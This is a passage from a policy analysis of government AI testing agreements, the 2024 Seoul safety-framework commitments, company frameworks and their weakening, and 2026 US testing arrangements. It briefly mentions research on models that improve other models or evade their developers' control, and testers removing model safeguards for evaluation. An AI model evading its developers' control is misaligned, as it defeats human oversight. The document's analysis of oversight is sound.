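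The memorandum did not prevent the cuts in testing time, and may not have been meant to. NIST's summary includes no minimum testing period, and most of the complaints concerned OpenAI's testing as a whole rather than CAISI's part in it. OpenAI and NIST did not disclose how long CAISI had with each model in their accounts of 2025. OpenAI had also begun rushing its testing before the memorandum, with GPT-4o. It seems to have added a government tester and let it examine models more deeply, while giving many of its other testers less time. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models were better tested overall.

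### Did the labs sign to head off a state law?

NIST announced the memoranda on 29 August 2024, the same day that California's State Senate approved SB 1047. The bill would have put safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models, with penalties for breaking them. The State Assembly had passed it the day before, so it now needed only the governor's signature.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement and said it was "important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic took this as a dig at the Californian bill. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) also mentioned the bill. OpenAI had written to Californian lawmakers with concerns about it. A voluntary federal agreement would have helped the company argue that a state law was unnecessary, and breaking the agreement carried no penalty.

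Altman cited "many reasons" for preferring the national level but didn't list them, and some reasons to prefer it have nothing to do with avoiding regulation. For example, the federal government has experts on biological weapons and cyberattacks that a state does not. His remark shows that OpenAI wanted the federal government rather than California to oversee testing, but not that OpenAI would have refused to sign if there had been no bill.

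What other companies did also counts against the theory. Google and Meta had sent letters of concern about SB 1047 too, but neither signed a memorandum with US AISI that August. Anthropic did sign one, although it had pushed for amendments to make the bill less burdensome. If fear of the bill had been the main motive, Google and Meta should have been as keen to sign as OpenAI was. Four companies are too few to be conclusive, and each may have had other motives.

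The labs' conduct after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 is better evidence. Labs that had signed only to defeat the bill could then have let the testing lapse, since the memoranda did not bind them. Instead, OpenAI gave the institutes access to o1 before releasing it that December, and both labs gave government testers deeper access in 2025. Other state bills may have kept up the pressure, but the labs continued to cooperate with CAISI even after California passed a narrower law, SB 53. Anthropic published a framework for complying with that law in December 2025.

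The bill may still have affected the timing. Officials and companies often hurry to finish an agreement when a law is close, and the announcement came at a very useful time for OpenAI. But a lab's reason for signing an agreement does not determine the agreement's later effects. OpenAI may have wanted the memorandum as an argument against SB 1047 and still have had a team of government hackers finding vulnerabilities in its product a year later.

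## The 2024 Seoul commitments on safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The deadline was the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Anyone can look up whether and when a company published its framework, so this promise is much easier to check than the testing agreements in Washington and London.

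### What the companies promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The companies agreed to:

1. set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how they chose them;
2. describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds;
3. set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold, which "in the extreme" meant not developing or deploying it at all;
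4. report publicly on how they were carrying this out, and explain what part outsiders played.

Each company would choose its own thresholds. The text required that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model had crossed one, but it did not assign anyone to do so. A company could also change its approach later if it published its reasons.

Another paragraph repeats the eight White House promises of 2023 almost item by item. Nine of the 16 companies had already made those promises.

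Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that the labs had failed to share models with British testers. The department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

### Who published, and when

Four more companies joined after the summit: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA. The table marks these companies with an asterisk. Their names come from comparing the original list with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks which companies have published policies.

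| Company | First safety framework | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Four days before Seoul |
| Naver, Magic* | Summer 2024 | Before the deadline |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Just before the deadline |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Final version six months late |
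| NVIDIA* | By March 2025 | Probably a few weeks late |
| IBM, Samsung | Published other documents | No framework for severe risks |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI*, Minimax* | None by December 2025 | Missed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek (did not sign) | None | No promise |

Of the 16 companies that signed in Seoul, three already had a framework. Six more published one by the deadline, and xAI published a draft that month. METR counted no frameworks from the other six.

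IBM only summarised the AI governance practices it already had. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR did not count either document as a framework for managing severe risks.

The dates for xAI and NVIDIA are less certain. The copy of xAI's draft that METR linked to has 20 February in its file name, although xAI may have posted an earlier one. An early version of METR's list included xAI's draft but put NVIDIA among the companies that had not published. By March, METR counted NVIDIA among those that had.

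Magic may have signed because it already had a framework, which it published in the summer of 2024. The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one addition of new signers, on 7 February 2025. If Magic joined around then, the commitments did not prompt its framework, and its presence among the signers is a selection effect. 01.AI and Minimax, which apparently joined on 7 February, had three days to meet the deadline and missed it.

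The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had signed the commitments but still had not published their frameworks.

All twelve frameworks on METR's list come from signers, but this is weak evidence that signing mattered because there are few non-signers to compare them with. Nearly every large Western developer signed, and the two prominent companies that neither signed nor published, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are both Chinese. The three Chinese signers (Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax) didn't publish either, so signing seems to have made no difference among Chinese companies. METR points to an article from Carnegie, a think tank, on Chinese AI safety commitments that mirror the Seoul text, so even the non-signers may have made a similar promise at home.

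### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline with a document that omitted most of what it had promised to include. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements. METR had done the same check in March 2025, so the two counts show how the documents changed in their first year.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Missing in December 2025 |
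|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | None |

The companies had promised the first three elements in Seoul. By December 2025, only six of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting both deployment and development. Three belonged to the companies that had frameworks before Seoul, and the other three were from G42, Meta and Microsoft.

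*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded how much each company had committed to, while METR recorded whether an element was present. The researchers, who work at the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

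These scores are low partly because the researchers chose a very demanding standard, as they acknowledge. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would still have scored only 54%. It is more useful to compare the frameworks with each other. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul average 29%, and the nine that published afterwards average 16%. Some of this gap may exist because the first three have had longer to revise their documents, but the deadline seems to have produced thinner frameworks than companies had written without one. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which scored highest of the nine at 24%.)

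Every company scored below 25% on defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could verify. Most relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". This falls short of the Seoul requirement that it be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had a panel of experts grade nine companies in 2026. Anthropic got a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Zhipu and Mistral, the two graded signers that had published nothing, got a D− and an F. So did the two non-signers, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signing without publishing anything apparently did little to raise a company's grade. These grades aren't fully independent of the SaferAI scores, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

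### Did the companies act differently?

The best evidence that a safety framework can change what a company does comes from labs that had one before Seoul. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, to some of its models under a policy it first published in 2023. OpenAI's framework required adequate biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent. Both labs would probably have had these policies without the Seoul summit.

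Among the companies that published later, Meta is the most promising case. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had conducted more internal and external evaluations, and moved it from sixth to fourth place in its overall ranking. The institute lists both Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks as "substantially implemented". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs two years after Seoul. But Meta also updated its framework as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may have contributed more to the improvement than the summit did.

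The evidence about xAI is mostly negative. xAI had committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results normally appear. In tests of hacking ability, Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds that xAI had set in its February draft of the framework. In August, xAI published the final framework without those thresholds.

xAI might argue that a draft could not bind it. But the draft was the only framework it had when it released Grok 4, and it had promised a finished one by February. The final version was weaker in other ways too. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards, and changed many statements of what it "would" do to what it "may" do. In the draft it had committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version it wrote "we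 may notify". The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. xAI also left the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey unanswered, having responded to earlier ones.

Google DeepMind also loosened its framework in 2025. One threshold had covered AI that greatly speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The company removed the figure and referred only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function", and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes either. They caution that a company may simplify its public documents while improving what it does internally. Still, both companies had promised in Seoul to explain publicly any changes to their approach,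 one of the few promises in the text that take almost no effort to keep.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic did give its reasons when it made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause developing and deploying its models if they were about to reach a new level of danger and it could not put adequate protections in place. The third version, adopted in February 2026, dropped this pledge. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic would now only consider a pause, and its decision would depend on what its competitors were doing.

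Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would fall behind while its less careful rivals continued. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "living document" and wrote in it that the risks to society "depend on the actions of many developers".

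The previous version of Anthropic's framework already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached the same level of danger first, because Anthropic would then be adding only a little to the total risk. The 2026 rewrite applied this reasoning to the central pledge, where before it had justified only an exception.

This argument is serious, because a pause by one company could leave the world no safer if the others used the time to catch up. But every developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure risk against their competitors,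 one company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest.

The Seoul commitments could have helped with this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. If each had trusted the others to do this, none would have needed to fear that pausing would leave it behind. Anthropic's argument suggests that it didn't trust them, and it had little reason to. Nobody was checking whether the companies kept the promise, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never made it.

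It is unclear from the text of the Seoul commitments whether Anthropic broke them. The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, and the text allows companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to evolve if they explain why. Anthropic explained itself at length, so it can argue that it followed the procedure. On a stricter reading, a company may change how it keeps a promise but may not drop it.

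A company that writes its own terms can therefore remove one when it becomes burdensome, which is when outsiders most need it. Some flexibility is reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew how best to test or protect these models, and a rule that made sense then may be useless now. But xAI dropped its thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded them, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had learned something or was avoiding embarrassment. Publication at least lets outsiders notice such changes. Anthropic's policy lists all five of its versions by date, so anyone can compare them and see what the company used to promise.

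### How much of the publishing was due to Seoul

Companies published three frameworks in the eight months before the summit and two in the eight months after it. Seven more appeared in February and March 2025, around the deadline. METR still counted twelve in December. Under a general trend towards publishing, new frameworks would probably have appeared more evenly and kept appearing after the Paris summit. Perhaps only unwilling companies were left by March, but that would not explain why five others all published within days of the deadline.

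The three earliest frameworks are harder to attribute. METR had introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* claims that the company's own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". This is plausible for OpenAI, which published three months later. Google DeepMind published after eight months, four days before Seoul, when it presumably knew what it was about to sign. The summit may have helped to produce that framework as well, in which case the count of companies that had one "before Seoul" understates the summit's influence.

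The Seoul commitments were probably the main reason that Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published safety frameworks when they did, and possibly the main reason that Naver and NVIDIA did too. The commitments may only have brought publication forward by a year or so for the largest of these companies, since European and Californian rules now require such frameworks from many leading developers. Without the commitments, smaller companies outside those rules might never have published one. Lawmakers also drew on the frameworks that already existed, so the commitments may have made the rules easier to write.

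There is much less reason to think the Seoul commitments made companies act more safely. The companies that followed their frameworks most visibly had written them before the summit, and xAI, which wrote its framework for the deadline, released a major model without the report it had promised.

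## The 2026 American agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made in May 2026 with CAISI, the American testing centre, do not seem to be public, unlike the safety frameworks that companies published for the Seoul deadline. Most of what outsiders know about the agreements' terms comes from a five-paragraph press release by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and a blog post by Microsoft.

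### What CAISI was already doing

In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, NIST described five kinds of testing or access. CAISI had already done four of them with OpenAI or Anthropic.

| What NIST described | Earlier examples at the centre |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 |
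| Testing after release | ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 |
| Models with reduced or removed safeguards | Unprotected versions of a Claude model, 2025 |
| Evaluators from several agencies | Experts from the NSA and other agencies in the o1 tests, 2024 |
| Testing in classified environments | None known |

NIST wrote that developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards, which also suggests that much of this was routine. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to similar terms in 2024, and that Google, Microsoft and xAI have now agreed to them too.

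Of the terms in these agreements, testing in classified environments is the most likely to be new. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the centre in June 2025, he told it to conduct "unclassified evaluations", according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026). The difference could matter a great deal in tests for dangerous knowledge, because checking whether a model's advice on chemical weapons is correct may require secret information that testers can't put on a lab's ordinary servers. But NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" classified testing, so it may not have happened yet.

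NIST also said the agreements were flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Without the texts of the agreements, it is unclear whether this means that CAISI can ask for a new kind of test without renegotiating or that a lab can decide each time how much access to give.

### The 40 evaluations

NIST reported a total of more than 40 completed evaluations on the day it announced the new agreements, so most or all of those evaluations must have been done before the agreements.

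The centre had tested at least 17 models by then, according to NIST's reports and the labs' accounts. This count excludes the older models that it used for comparison in 2024.

| Group | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| American models tested before release or with early access | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, ChatGPT Agent, Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 |
| Released American models tested for comparison | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 |
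| Chinese models | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and V4 Pro; Kimi K2 Thinking; Qwen3-Next-80B | 6 |

The centre needed no agreement to test the Chinese models, because their developers let anyone download them. It published detailed results for several. In September 2025 NIST reported on three DeepSeek models, which the centre had compared with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. On 1 May 2026, four days before the new agreements, NIST published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it placed about eight months behind the leading American models.

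It is unclear whether the 40 evaluations include those of Chinese models. NIST wrote that the agreements with developers allow testing before and after release, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 "such evaluations". Taken literally, "such" excludes the Chinese models. Outsiders can then name only five evaluations that clearly depended on a lab's cooperation, which leaves about 35 unidentified. If every model in the table counts, more than 20 are still unidentified. CAISI may also have counted one model several times, for example once for hacking and once for biology.

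If some of the missing evaluations covered models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, those labs were already cooperating with the centre, and the new agreements recorded what they did. If all of them covered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the agreements gave the centre access to models from three more labs. Publishing the number of evaluations for each lab would settle this without revealing anything about a model.

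NIST disclosed that some of the models "remain unreleased". One of them may have been Anthropic's Mythos, which the company announced in April. The public got a version only in the second week of June, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### What each new lab had done before

Of the three companies, Google DeepMind had the most experience of government testing. It had given the British institute Gemini Ultra and Gemini 3 before release, so it already knew how to prepare an unreleased model for government testers. In December 2025 it also promised Britain priority access for 36 months. Since it was already sharing models with the British government, it would probably have shared them with the American government if asked, even without an agreement. The agreement still expanded American testing if CAISI had received no Gemini models before,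 but NIST did not say whether CAISI had received any.

Microsoft described its American agreement in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which also announced its British one. The company wrote that it regularly does many kinds of testing itself, but that national security testing "necessarily must be a collaborative endeavor with governments", because only they have the expertise. Much of the American work it described is research on methods. Microsoft and NIST plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and procedures for adversarial tests, which probe a model for misuse and unexpected behaviour. They also plan to build on Microsoft's tools for detecting compromised models.

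This research could remain useful beyond any single test, since a good dataset can be used to test many models. It also means Microsoft agreed to do more than hand over models. Microsoft called its partnerships with the two governments "new and expanded", so it may have cooperated with one or both before, but it gave no example of an earlier government test.

xAI had the most room to improve. In 2025 it had released Grok 4 without a model card and dropped a commitment to have outsiders attack its safeguards. It is also unclear whether it had given the British institute early access. An agreement to give CAISI unreleased models with reduced safeguards would be a large change for such a company. But xAI had also weakened promises when they became inconvenient, so a signature from xAI is weaker evidence of future testing than one from Google DeepMind.

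| | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs taking part | New signer; Britain already tested its models | New signer in both countries | New signer; earlier government testing unclear |
| Models covered | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Timing | Before release; number of days undisclosed | Before release; number of days undisclosed | Before release; number of days undisclosed |
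| Depth | Reduced safeguards | Reduced safeguards and jointly designed tests | Reduced safeguards |
| What follows a fault | Voluntary repair | Voluntary repair; Microsoft plans to apply the lessons | Voluntary repair |
| Likely effect | Extended an existing practice to a second government | Probably expanded | Probably expanded, if xAI delivers models |

Meta was not among the five labs with agreements, though it published a safety framework for its most capable models in 2025. Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it wrote that every major American lab now takes part.

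Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the agreements from its website by Monday 11 May, within a week of publishing it. The link led to an error message and later to the centre's home page. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI security-test deal* reported that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal, and that the three companies made no public statement about it. The text survived because NIST had also emailed it out.

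Nobody has reported that the agreements themselves ended, but the removal makes them a little easier to abandon because journalists and officials have less to cite if a lab stops cooperating.

### The renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to align them with Lutnick's instructions and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Outsiders don't have the texts, so they have to infer the changes from what NIST wrote about each version.

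The 2024 announcement was about "AI safety research". The 2026 announcement was about "national security testing" and did not contain the word "safety". In 2024 NIST planned to work with the British institute on improvements to suggest to the labs, but in 2026 it did not mention Britain. It gave a new purpose, to help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Lutnick's instructions also put the centre in charge of evaluating foreign adversaries' systems.

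The tests probably changed less than the language. In 2024 the centre had tested o1 on hacking, biology and writing software. Lutnick's instructions listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which mostly overlap with those subjects. The centre also kept working with Britain's institute, and the two published a joint evaluation of a Chinese model in July 2026. The most likely loss is research on dangers that don't come from a human attacker, such as models that improve other models or evade their developers' control. Lutnick didn't list these, but he introduced his list with "such as", so the centre may still study them.

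The partnerships survived the change of government, though the new administration rewrote their purpose. In September 2025 NIST wrote that the centre had assisted American developers with security "for the last year", a period that began under President Biden. The new administration could easily have ended its predecessor's agreements, since they were not binding.

Anthropic's agreement also survived the company's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic by February 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump's China AI fight reignites*. The company was formally designated a supply chain risk a month later. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to phase out the government's use of Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian",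 and two lawsuits were still open in May, when the Commerce Department confirmed that its partnership with the company was continuing.

This is good evidence that the relationship was durable, but weaker evidence that the memorandum made it durable, because both sides had other reasons to continue. Anthropic had supported government testing for years, and ending it during a lawsuit about national security would have looked bad. Officials wanted to know what Mythos could do to computer networks, and they might have arranged the tests without any memorandum.

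The dispute also disrupted the centre's leadership. In April the administration had chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as the centre's director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but held it for only four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cited. At first it was unclear whether he would stay at the centre in another role. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal AI Safety Org*, withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave.

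### Money and leadership

With five partners instead of two, CAISI could expect many more models to test. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* says Congress gives it $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

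The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff, and it tests many of the same labs' models. Transformer noted that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately. In 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described CAISI's work in detail, its staff had found serious flaws in both companies' products. According to Transformer, the staff still includes some of the best technical experts in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models with human intentions.

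In early June OpenAI urged the government to strengthen CAISI, and it has also asked for more funding for the centre. A lab that only wanted to look cooperative would have little reason to ask for a better-funded tester, though OpenAI might still prefer a strong voluntary centre to a regulator.

Congress has considered two bills that would help. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, more than the British institute receives. As of July 2026 its sponsors had not introduced it, and it had lost most Democrats' support over a clause that would override state laws.

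The centre's leadership has been even less secure than its budget. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned after a few months. MeriTalk counted his departure as the second change of leader in three months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, so the head of NIST was also running it.

Testing seems to have continued through all this. Two sources told Transformer in July that the centre was still testing models and doing research as it always had. Frequent changes in leadership are more likely to have weakened its ability to press a reluctant company for an extra week with a model, or to persuade other officials to take a result seriously.

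### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June on testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. Officials worried that criminals or hostile states could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

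There is a reasonable case for keeping some results secret, because a report that explains how a model broke into a network could help others do the same. But that risk doesn't justify withholding every report, since the centre could publish a model's overall scores and leave out the methods.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said CAISI had published its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models so that developers and businesses could avoid unsafe Chinese products.

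The pause was partial. On 23 July NIST published its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and updated it on 12 August. The testers had asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best models.

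In the same assessment, NIST reported that the testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, so the labs were still allowing deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. The report included results for these models only as a comparison with Kimi K3.

AP's November report that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore a little too broad. According to NIST, the centre, under its new name, CAISSI, also issued guidance on responding to incidents during AI training and testing. The pause mattered most for reports on what the five labs had handed over. These were already rare, because the centre's main published evaluations in 2025 and early 2026 were of Chinese models. After June, outsiders had even less chance of learning whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had kept their side of the agreements.

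### Who listens to the testers

In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but Transformer reported that the test results had little influence on the decision and attributed it to a contest among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI was also only marginally involved when the administration delayed GPT-5.6 and later approved it.

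The executive order of 2 June had already moved some of the most sensitive work from CAISI to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which were to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work CAISI already did. If classified testing was the main addition in the May agreements, CAISI lost its lead role in part of that testing within a month. Reuters reported in October that CAISI still has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release.

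The same Reuters report, which draws on The Information, also suggests that the White House was involved in running the centre before the May agreements. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage it about six months before October, which would be around April. Three senior officials from the centre were now to report to the two men. In November, AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

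Critics told AP that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wanted nonpartisan experts to do the work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice saw the same pattern in other recent appointments. He argued that by treating model safety as a national security matter, the administration justified secrecy and pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

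Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what government testing was for if the largest labs were also hiring outside evaluators. Microsoft's post contains a partial answer, which is that governments have secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack. But this is an argument for a tester that specialises in national security, and it does little to address worries about privacy or discrimination.

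Others told AP that being closer to the White House could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made.

The events of June support this argument up to a point. The people who decided what to do about Mythos worked in or near the White House, while the testers who understood the model worked elsewhere. If the testers had reported to Kratsios and Cairncross, their results might have had more influence. But Cairncross was one of the officials who stopped the centre's public reports, and in September his office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain. Officials may listen more to testers who work for him, but those testers may find it harder to tell anyone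 outside the government when a decision contradicts their findings.

The change could affect the labs too. They agreed to share unreleased models with a technical agency that has no power to block a release. If the agency's staff report to officials who influence export controls, a lab may fear that discussing a weakness candidly will lead to an order to withdraw the model. It could then give testers only what the agreement requires, which may be little, judging by what is public.

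The newest proposal for mandatory testing would give the NSA, not the centre, direct access to models. Two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give their models to the NSA, which would have 30 days to review each one, with a possible 30-day extension. A lab would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

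The new Congress may at least find out more about the existing agreements. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. A committee with subpoena power could demand the texts of all five agreements and a list of each lab's evaluations.

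## The White House testing framework and accord of 2026

Four weeks after CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a voluntary testing scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed a separate accord, in which the companies promised to have their safety controls checked. In the same months, the labs paused training, stopped some evaluations and shelved a model. These were the largest visible changes of the year, but most had other causes.

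### What is known about the framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from the June order, which the White House weakened after industry objected. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in earlier drafts. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, called this "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He understood the order to cover only models that were a large step forward in hacking, such as Anthropic's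 Mythos, not each new version of an existing model.

Thirty days is much longer than the week or so that testers often get, but it is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. If Sacks is right about the scope, a lab could also release many ordinary upgrades without coming under the framework. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get a model early.

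The administration has not made the rest public. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report from tportal, says a White House official told Axios that the criteria for covered models and the test methods would go only to developers and researchers who need them. The official added that the government would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor a lab has to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for the text. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no public sign that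 the administration has released the text since.

It is also unclear who takes part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to tportal, and the White House claimed to be working with many more companies. However, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the same three labs and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the labs commented on an early draft and the agencies then finished the text without them.

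Semafor also reported that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, it mostly formalises existing testing, since CAISI already had agreements with five labs to test models before release. The most likely additions are the classified test for deciding which models are covered, the larger role for the NSA, and any companies that had no earlier agreement with CAISI.

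### Which releases did the government delay?

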